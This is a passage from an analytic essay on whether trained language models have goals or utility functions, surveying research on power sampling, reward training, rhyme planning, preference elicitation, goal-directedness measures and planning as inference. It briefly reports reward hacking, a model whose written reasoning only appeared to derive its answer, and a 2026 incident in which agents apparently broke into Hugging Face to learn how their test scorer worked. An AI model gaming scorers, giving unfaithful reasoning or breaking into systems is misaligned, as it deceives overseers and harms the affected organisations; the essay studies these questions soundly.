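Raising the probabilities of full texts to a power differs from sharpening each next word separately, which is commonly done by lowering the temperature. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a solution can start in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one continuation. The second has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two equally likely continuations, so each full text has a probability of 0.3. Raising the openings' probabilities to the fourth power favours the second opening by 0.6⁴ to 0.4⁴, or about 5 to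 1. Raising the full texts' probabilities to the fourth power favours the first opening by 0.4⁴ to 2 × 0.3⁴, or about 1.6 to 1. Sharpening full texts therefore favours openings that lead to a highly probable whole, which Karan and Du call an "implicit bias towards planning".

No computer can list every text, so the program works by revision. It writes a draft, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. It compares the two versions' probabilities and chooses one at random, with odds that favour the more probable version. This uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary writing. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a way to aim for the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster.

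The table gives the percentage of problems that one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved in Karan and Du's tests.

| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

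Power sampling nearly matches reward training on mathematics and slightly beats it on programming, which the reward-trained model was not trained on. But on mathematics, low temperature alone achieves two thirds of the gain from reward training, so power sampling adds less than a comparison with ordinary sampling suggests. Another comparison is also rather flattering to power sampling. With Phi-3.5-mini, it scored 73.2 percent on programming and the reward-trained version scored 13.4, but that version had become worse than the base model, which scored 21.3.

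Power sampling does less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent by training it with rewards. Power sampling from the base model produced no consistent gain on those problems. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it added about 2 points, compared with about 13 for reward training. Length was part of the problem, because under a limit of 8,192 tokens, power sampling nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer.

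So the sampling method does add a selection criterion, the probability of the whole text. The program computes this score and uses it to decide which draft to keep, so someone could fairly call it an explicit utility function over texts. It doesn't rank states of the bridge, or even right answers above wrong ones. The criterion works where probable reasoning tends to be correct, but for hard problems that connection seems too weak. Karan and Du also set the exponent to 4 because that gave the best results on reasoning tasks, so the choice of exponent added a little information about right answers, although accuracy changed little for values above 2.

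### A few decisions in a long solution

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain from reward training. They let the base model write each solution, but at every step they compared the tokens that the two models ranked as most likely. Where these differed, they used the reward-trained model's token. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens, but it raised the base model's AIME score from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, recovering about 90 percent of the gain.

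Nearly every solution by the reward-trained model began "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing only the word "Alright" at the start of the base model's solutions recovered 35 percent of the gain. The word probably leads the base model into a more careful kind of writing that it could already produce, since it's hard to see how "Alright" could carry mathematical knowledge. But the words borrowed from the reward-trained model later in the solution added more than the opening did. Inserting words like "Wait" by a fixed rule didn't reproduce their effect, and inserting the base model's own most probable word where the two models differed recovered only a small part of it.

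This supports a middle position. The base model could do nearly all the writing, but it lacked a disposition to continue in the right way at a few points, and the reward supplied one. Such a small change can matter a great deal because everything after a borrowed word depends on it. The solutions with borrowed words were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

### Problems out of reach

Other experiments suggest that reward training can produce abilities that the base model lacked in practice. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper, ProRL, found this after prolonged training on ordinary reasoning problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe studied the question in a controlled setting where they could check every step.

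They trained a model from scratch to apply rules for shortening strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the correct single letter. Many of the problems were too long to finish one rule at a time within the limit of 256 tokens, so solving them required shortcuts. For example, the model could combine these two rules and turn "bae" straight into "a".

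Before reward training, the model solved 17.5 percent of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. After reward training, it reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts. During the training, it first got better at the simple rules, and much later began to combine them into valid shortcuts that it reused.

A second training method copied only the successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but then got stuck, because a successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and copying preserves that step. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes steps that appear mostly in failures less likely. Both methods produced many shortcuts but kept different ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gain in accuracy when they rewarded a 4-billion-parameter language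 model for simplifying logic circuits.

This can be true even if the base model already had all the parts. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model has a 20 percent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the solution is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, so even a thousand attempts would almost certainly fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the chance at each step to 90 percent, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 percent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that training improves the model at solvable sub-tasks and so lets it build longer solutions that the base model didn't produce.

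This also fits the locality account, since text can supply separate links that a model must then learn to chain reliably. In an experiment in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small model learned component skills separately and then received rewards for combining them. It scored 37 percent on a test of generalisation, compared with 10 percent for a model that had studied worked examples of the combinations.

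The evidence outside such controlled settings is more mixed. *KARL* (2026) reports that a reward-trained research agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. That is a large gain, but sixteen attempts is few, and the base models Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows problems that a base model failed to solve and finds that some became solvable during training. Luck could account for part of this. If a model has a one-in-500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there is a 60 percent chance that it fails 256 times in a row, and then a 40 percent chance that it succeeds in the next 256 attempts without any training. The paper also raises a good objection to Yue and colleagues. Training too long on problems a model can already solve may reduce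 the variety of its answers, so a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new.

Training with a reward has clearer limits on the kind of novelty it produces. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a reward-trained model solved 60 to 70 percent of programming problems that combined familiar skills in unfamiliar ways, but almost none that needed a qualitatively new idea. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on familiar kinds of mathematics problems but hardly any on problems that required a new strategy.

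The training formula explains part of this. If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by having a teacher write solutions to a few problems at the edge of the model's ability before each round of rewards. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts was then on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. The teacher supplied the new ideas, and the reward made the model use them consistently.

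These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Reward training mostly makes a model more likely to produce what the base model could already write. When a solution is a long chain of such pieces, making each piece more likely can turn a practically impossible solution into a routine one. Most of the comparisons involve models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and much longer training might do more than this.

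Prediction alone therefore explains why intermediate steps help and where most of them come from, but not how a model reliably finds the right steps on hard problems. Finding those steps takes some further selection, and in the successful cases that selection used knowledge of which answers were correct.

### Is a reward for correct answers a goal?

None of this shows that the trained model wants to be correct. DeepSeek's reward was only a training objective, and the prompt contained the question and formatting instructions but not the reward. The checker was used only during training, which left the network assigning different probabilities to the next word than before.

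A model that checks its algebra, finds a mistake and starts again behaves as if it were trying to get the right answer. This as-if description is easy to justify because it predicts what the model will do on new problems. The model is also an agent by Butlin's criterion, because training favoured its words for what they led to later.

It is much less clear whether anything inside the model corresponds to the description, because at least three mechanisms could produce the same solutions. The model might have a large set of habits, such as checking a result after squaring both sides of an equation. It might represent the problem's correct answer as a target and pick steps that it predicts will lead there, as the Logic Theorist did with its theorems. Or it might represent the checker and pick steps that it predicts the checker will accept. When the checker is reliable, all three receive the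 same reward, so we can't tell from the training record which one the model uses.

A checker that makes mistakes can reward a model for poor work. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use neural networks to judge reasoning, because it had observed that models in large-scale training learn to score well with such judges without doing the task well, which is called *reward hacking*. It did use such judges for general questions, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use seemed to lead to reward hacking. Reward hacking shows that training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, whether or not the designers wanted it, but not that the model has the reward as its goal, since training would also strengthen a habit that earned high scores by accident.

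Evidence from inside such models is suggestive at best. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted mistakes in written reasoning and tested how well a simple detector could find them from a small model's internal activity. If the reward had given the model a better standard for judging its steps, the detector should have improved during training. Its score instead stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the model's accuracy had risen only from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, so there was little improvement to explain. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies a set of internal features that training only strengthened and a smaller set of 13 that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, though these 13 could be part of a habit as easily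 as a goal.

Habit better explains the part of the gain that Zhang and colleagues recovered with the word "Alright", since the base model improved without ever having received a reward. The later decisions could also be habits, or they could involve some comparison of where different steps lead. If the model does compare steps, it need only aim for an answer that fits the question, which it could do without having a preference about whether anyone crosses the bridge.

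## Do trained language models turn out to have goals or utilities?

A model could write the same algebra out of habit or by deliberately comparing options, so we can't tell from its solutions whether it works toward a target. Researchers have therefore examined models' internal activity, asked models to choose between outcomes, and watched them pursue goals in small artificial worlds.

### Choosing the rhyme first

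Anyone who writes the second line of a rhyming couplet has to think ahead. If the first line ends in "grab it", the second could end in "rabbit" or "habit", but the words before the rhyme have to make sense with it. A writer who considered only the next word would often reach the end of the line without a rhyme that fits.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model made by Anthropic. They gave it a first line about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. Before the model wrote any of the second line, the parts of the network that stand for "rabbit" were active, and that line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this activity, the line ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", the line ended in "green", with earlier words that led up to it.

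The interventions are stronger evidence than the early activity, which might have had no effect on the line. Changing the representation changed the words, so the model must have been using it to choose them. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls this *implicit planning*, meaning that a model may select its next token to prepare for a later one it predicts. The paper describes the Haiku study as qualitative and proposes much simpler tests that also cover question answering.

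Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, includes a less benign example of the same pattern. The model settled on the result of a calculation first and then found steps that led to it, so its written reasoning only appeared to derive the answer from the evidence.

Training on prediction alone could produce planning of this sort. Suppose that poets finish the couplet with "rabbit" 60 percent of the time and "habit" 40 percent. The word "starving" appears in one in ten of the rabbit lines and one in a hundred of the habit lines. Its overall probability is then

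$$0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.01=0.064$$

A model that ignored the endings would have trouble getting this number right. Estimating the last word early therefore helps a model predict well, and when a program uses the model to generate text, that estimate also guides the text.

Planning a rhyme is goal-directed in a narrow sense, since the model picks words that lead to a represented ending, but that ending is only a feature of the text a few words ahead. A translator working into German similarly plans ahead to put the verb at the end, whether or not she agrees with the speech. To want an outcome in the world, a system would have to choose words for their effects once someone reads them. The rhyme experiment also doesn't show that the model has any utility function, because a model can plan an ending without ranking the possible endings.

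### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Researchers have mostly tried to find out what models favour in the world by asking them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

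They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To predict how often the model picks the first of two outcomes, the researchers divide the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

$$z=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}$$

The normal curve then converts $z$ into a probability, which is 50 percent when $z$ is 0. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, $z$ is 1 and the model should pick the first outcome 84 percent of the time. The researchers checked whether the fitted numbers predicted the answers to comparisons they had left out of the fitting.

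The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models' preferences among three outcomes were circular less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choices. Larger models also ranked lotteries more consistently with expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

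This is good evidence of an as-if utility function for a certain kind of question. Mazeika and colleagues also claim that value systems have emerged inside the models. They trained simple detectors to predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and in larger models the detectors predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities. But a model that understands people has to represent the fact that they would rather cure a sick child than own a parrot. The detectors show that a model has this information, but not that it uses the information to choose its actions, so they don't establish that it has an explicit utility function.

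The paper's best-known results are exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get these rates, the researchers fitted a curve for $N$ units of each good:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

This curve can turn a mild preference into a large ratio. Suppose $a$ is 0.2 for both countries and $b$ is 0.46 higher for Japan. Since 0.2 × ln 10 is about 0.46, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives. But with variances of 0.5, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life only 68 percent of the time. The ratio is large partly because multiplying the number of lives by ten has little effect on the model's choices. Being so insensitive to the number of lives is a fault in a moral adviser, but a different one from valuing one nationality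 ten times as much as another.

### What happens when the options change places

When asked to choose between two outcomes, some models tend to answer with the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome it labels. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when a model has to pick. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders of the outcomes gives each one 50 percent. They show that utility functions fit much better after this averaging, which supports their interpretation.

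Averaging forced choices can't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley described, though, because someone with either might pick at random, and the average would be 50 percent in both cases. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* don't replicate when a model may answer that it is indifferent.

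Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They listed the possible answers in reverse, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These trivial changes of format often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between different countries' average answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mazeika and colleagues had run similar checks on GPT-4o and a smaller version, and got nearly the same rankings after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors and relabelling the options. The two findings are compatible because a model will rank the child above the parrot under any sensible wording, and large differences like that keep the overall ranking stable even when many close comparisons flip. So the fitted utilities are more reliable for large differences than for a slight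 preference between two policies.

### Ranking cities without liking them

Fitting one noisy utility function assumes that inconsistent answers are random slips. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven openly available models. If it holds, a model that picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The models broke this rule more than random error could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. In a runaway-car dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

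A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such circles. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of this kind and found that these mixtures often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did. The table gives the effective number of rankings for three of the models.

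| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Funnier joke | Larger city | Longer half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One ranking is sometimes enough, so the result doesn't refute the claim that some models have coherent preferences. Chawla and colleagues suggest that several rankings arise because a model learns from many writers with different values. That is plausible for moral dilemmas, but differences in values can't explain why GPT-OSS 20B seems to have two rankings of cities by population.

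The columns about cities and half-lives raise a more basic problem for this whole line of work, which is that we can't tell from coherent answers whether a model is reporting a judgment or a desire. Gemma 3 12B's choices between cities fit a single ranking, so a utility function describes them well. But the model was asked which of two cities is larger, so nobody would conclude that it wants cities to be large. When it is asked which outcome it prefers, it may likewise be reporting a judgment, such as which outcome most people or a good assistant would call better. Chawla and colleagues are careful to say only that the models behave *as if* they had the rankings.

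Models also don't reliably produce one coherent ranking when they judge someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models judge what a person would pay for various items. Suppose a model says a person would pay £20 for a lamp and £8 for a mug. It should then say she would pay £12 to swap the mug for the lamp. The models' answers departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. A shopping program that relies on such answers may maximise a utility function that represents neither the model's preferences nor the customer's.

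### Choosing a task and having to do it

A model doesn't have to act on its survey answers, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. For example, a model could choose between alphabetising a short list and one twice as long, or between writing a few metaphors and writing twice as many. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work than for creative work, and this pattern was stronger in more capable models.

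Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like. Such a question scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question about one time in seven. The models' favourite questions were ones the researchers had written to match what models produce when told to write anything they like. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure", though it could also mean that models tend to pick whatever they are already most likely to write.

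As in *Utility Engineering*, the more capable models had fewer circular preferences. Because the choices led to real tasks, this result strengthens the case for an as-if utility function. Wang and colleagues define preferences as stable dispositions to choose, and by that definition the models clearly have some. But the choices affected only which task a model got, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would do anything else to get the tasks it favours.

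Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences a model shows in forced choices affect how well it does other tasks. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models and fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 percent of held-back answers. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures or translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was sometimes near the top of that model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Other models judged the entries without seeing which outcome would be funded.

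If the fitted utilities motivated the models, the better prize should have produced better writing. Entries written for the better prize won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a plea for effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models had room to improve. The cause at stake could also matter. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, entries lost about 60 percent of the time to those written with no prize on offer.

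This is the most damaging result for the idea that the fitted utilities are goals. The fitted functions predicted the models' choices very accurately, but not how well the models would work for the outcomes they had chosen. Many of the prizes were lives saved in one group or another, and a decent person might work equally hard for any of them, which could explain why the preferred prizes didn't lead to better work. But this probably doesn't explain why those prizes didn't improve the writing compared with no prize, since a decent person would probably work harder to save some lives than none.

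### Measuring effort with blocks

Another approach is to give a model a goal and see how hard it works. Ordinary test scores don't measure this, since a model can fail through inability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by using all its abilities. If $R$ is its average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the result of using its abilities fully, then

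$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}$$

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with some error each time. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model could average 17 centimetres by fully using its abilities but averages 16.5, it gains 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

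To estimate $R_c$, the researchers had each model measure a single block as its only task and recorded the model's errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks that measured tallest. Harder tasks required models to plan two towers of nearly equal height, or to build them while some actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted the work.

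Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. They took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash near the top, which suggests that the score measures a real property of a model.

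All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The measure covers only goals that appear in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would discourage careful measuring. A low score can therefore mean either that a model pursues the given goal weakly or that it has a strong disposition toward something else. The score measures how well a chosen goal describes behaviour, so it is evidence for or against an as-if description.

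### The goal square and the useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time through a grid of walls and open squares toward a marked goal square. On the smallest grids, 97 percent of its moves were steps along a shortest route to the goal, compared with 79 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

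Arghal and colleagues also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal. Without a door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. An observer could describe this behavior as a weak second goal, or as a habit that sometimes interferes with the goal in the prompt.

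To see what the model represented, they trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction got up to about three quarters of the squares right and placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were sensible on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence isn't overwhelming, because the model has only four possible moves and sometimes two are equally good, so a mistaken move will often suit a slightly wrong grid by chance.

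A second decoder predicted upcoming moves from the same activity. Just after the model finished its written reasoning, the decoder was right about the next move 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. The model's activity evidently contained some information about its route in advance.

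A decoder can also find information that the network never uses. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They therefore leave the causal link open. The rhyme study has better causal evidence, because suppressing the activity for one word changed the line. The grid study comes closer to planning in a world, though that world is made of text symbols and the prompt states the goal. Neither study found that the model stores a score for each outcome.

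### How much cheese counts as the goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard object to the whole project, arguing that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. They ask us to imagine a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might go for cream cheese, or ignore cheese it couldn't eat until tomorrow. Each detail defines a slightly different goal, and the run through the maze fits many of them. Identifying the goal is harder with two mice, since what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do.

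They accept that judging a model against its own abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, could avoid some of the stranger cases, such as a stone that counts as seeking cheese because it can't move. They think looking inside the model doesn't remove their main worry, because someone still has to choose the examples of goal pursuit that the detector learns from.

Arghal and colleagues cite this objection and agree that behaviour alone isn't enough, so they added the decoders. But their useless key is a better answer to the question about cheese, because it separates two goals that had looked the same while every key opened a door. A researcher could do the same for the mouse by offering it cream cheese. No finite set of tests will rule out every rival description, but that is true of most claims about what causes behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score is always relative to a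 goal that someone proposes, but how well that goal predicts the mouse's behaviour in new mazes doesn't depend on the observer.

### The model and the characters it plays

Even if a goal clearly explains some text, it may belong to a character rather than to the model that wrote the text. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a writer using the name janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. People have goals, though the physical laws that govern them do not, and a model trained on text can similarly produce characters that have goals without having any itself. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues developed a related view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023).

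They give the example of twenty questions, in which a chat model says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and finally reveals it. If you rerun the last step, the model may name a different object that fits the same answers. So the model had not chosen an object in advance, although the character it was playing had. In the rhyme experiment, by contrast, the model did choose a rhyme before writing it. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a model has chosen its output in advance.

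Experiments on preferences fit the character view rather well. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer their questions as named politicians, and fitted a utility function to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits separate utilities to one model under six invented personalities and as the ordinary assistant. Each personality's most and least favoured tasks were consistent with its description. The same method can be used to fit a utility function to the assistant and to any other character the model plays, so the assistant's utilities could also be those of a character.

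To show that a goal belongs to the model, someone would have to find it in every character the model writes. Suppose a base model had the goal of keeping bridges open. It would understate the risk of ice whether it was writing as a weather forecaster, a nervous driver or a villain, even where this made the writing less realistic. Ignorance also causes errors, but those errors shouldn't all favour open bridges.

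Training on text works against such a bias. If the true probability of a closure is 0.73 and the model gives 0.60, its average penalty rises by

$$0.73\ln\frac{0.73}{0.60}+0.27\ln\frac{0.27}{0.40}\approx0.04$$

This is a small disadvantage, but it would recur each time the subject came up, so training would tend to remove the bias. A bias that appeared only in rare situations could survive, and a test would have to include those situations to find it.

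Training with rewards lacks this protection, since it makes certain outputs more likely whether or not they are good predictions. A commenter on a forum post by the writer gwern similarly thinks that a model trained on fixed text is less goal-directed than one trained by reinforcing its own samples. The commenter still considers the first model somewhat goal-directed, because it has to simulate goal-directed people to predict them well.

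The distinction between model and character is less reassuring when the character can act, because its actions have real effects whether the goals belong to the model or only to the character. After enough training, a model may also play the same assistant in nearly every conversation, even when the prompt doesn't describe the assistant. Attributing the goals only to the character then makes little practical difference, though it still helps predict what would happen if someone gave the model a different character to play.

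In 2026, agents built on such models pursued unauthorised aims in real incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer in their test worked. It is reasonable to describe these agents as if they had a goal, whether or not the goal belonged to a character. But the incident doesn't show that the agents stored a utility function, or that text prediction gave them the aim. Developers had trained these models well beyond prediction and given them tools. The base models presumably supplied much of the knowledge the attack required. To trace the aim to prediction, researchers would have to put a base model in the same test and see the same attack, and even then the model might only be continuing a story about hackers.

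## Are inference and goal pursuit two descriptions of one process?

Anyone who tries to trace a system's aim assumes that its predictions and its goals are different things. Some mathematics makes that assumption look doubtful, because it lets a system choose actions by inference alone, without a separate search for the best outcome. If prediction and goal pursuit are the same calculation, the two positions about reasoning differ only in wording.

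### Assuming that the day went well

Suppose a walker can take the left path, which has a reward (that is, a utility) of 0, or the right path, which has a reward of 1. An ordinary planner compares the rewards and goes right. In *planning as inference*, also called control as inference, the planner instead assumes that the walk went well and infers which path the walker probably took.

The computer scientist Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard method. (He is not Lionel Levine, the mathematician who wrote *Math for AI Safety*.) He adds a variable that equals 1 if an action was "optimal" and 0 if it wasn't, and sets the probability of 1 at $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of an action $a$, on the assumption that it was optimal:

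$$P(a\mid \text{optimal})=\frac{P(a)\,e^{r(a)}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{r(b)}}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability of the action before anyone assumes success. If the walker was equally likely to take either path, the right path gets

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{1}}{0.5\,e^{0}+0.5\,e^{1}}\approx0.73$$

and the left path gets 0.27. The walker doesn't always take the better path, because the method makes better actions more probable without ruling out the others. If both rewards were five times as large, she would go right 99 percent of the time, and ordinary maximisation is the limit as the rewards grow.

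$e^1$ is about 2.7, which can't be a probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the method needs rewards of zero or less, unless $e^r$ is used only as a weight. The answer is the same either way, since rewards of −1 and 0 give weights of 0.37 and 1, and the right path still has a probability of 0.73.

Inferring and choosing match this closely only when actions have predictable results. Suppose the walker can take a safe route with a reward of 1 or a shortcut over thin ice, which is worth 5 if the ice holds (one time in ten) and −5 if it breaks. The shortcut's expected reward is −4, so a sensible planner avoids it. But its weight is 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁻⁵, or about 14.8, against 2.7 for the safe route, so the inference gives it a probability of about 85 percent. This happens because assuming the walker had a good day makes it more likely that the ice held.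 If you hear that she had a wonderful day, you can reasonably infer that she took the shortcut and the ice held, but it doesn't follow that taking the shortcut is a good plan.

Sergey Levine points out that the basic method is risk-seeking in this way. The usual fix keeps the assumption of success from changing the probabilities of what the ice does. The weight of each route is then $e$ raised to its expected reward, and the shortcut's share falls below 1 percent. This works, but it adds a distinction, absent from plain conditioning, between what the walker controls and what she doesn't.

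*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) raises a different objection, that $e^r$ isn't the probability that an action is best. A system that doesn't yet know the rewards can therefore reach arbitrarily bad conclusions about which actions are best. It may explore badly when a reward comes after a long series of unfamiliar steps.

A second walker goes right 73 percent of the time purely out of habit, so his prior probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73 and both his rewards are 0. The formula gives the same result as before, so someone who watched both walkers for years couldn't tell which of them prefers to cross the river. Sergey Levine relies on this equivalence when he assumes that all actions start out equally likely. He can move any uneven prior into the reward, because multiplying by $P(a)$ has the same effect as adding $\ln P(a)$ to $r(a)$. Here ln 0.73 − ln 0.27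 is about 1, which matches the first walker's preference.

Changing the walkers' surroundings helps a little to tell them apart. If a landowner swaps the paths and tells both walkers, the first will go left to reach the river, while the second will go right as usual and end up in the village. But if the second walker's expectation is about where he ends up rather than which path he takes, he will also go left, just as someone who wants to cross would.

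### Expecting what you want

One theory of the brain treats goals as expectations of that kind. According to the free energy principle, as the psychologist Gershman (2019) summarises it, the brain seeks to minimise surprise. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, the same quantity engineers use as a penalty when training language models. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues extended the principle from perception to action and called the result *active inference*. A creature can reduce surprise by revising its beliefs or by acting to make the world match them. Lionel Levine gives the example of a creature that strongly "expects" a body temperature of 37°C. It finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

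In the title of a 2012 paper, Friston and two colleagues called this "optimal control without cost functions". A cost function is a utility function with the sign reversed. *What is value* describes how prior beliefs can replace cost functions. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, describe a creature that acts to close the gap between the states it desires and the states it can reach.

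Lionel Levine compares this picture of an agent, the *active predictor*, with the economists' picture of an agent as a *utility maximiser*. Both have a model of the world. The maximiser adds a utility function, while the predictor adds a *goal distribution* $g$, which gives high probability to the observations it would like. The predictor scores each policy $\pi$ as follows, and lower scores are better:

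$$\mathcal F(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[-\ln g(x)]-I_\pi(z;x)$$

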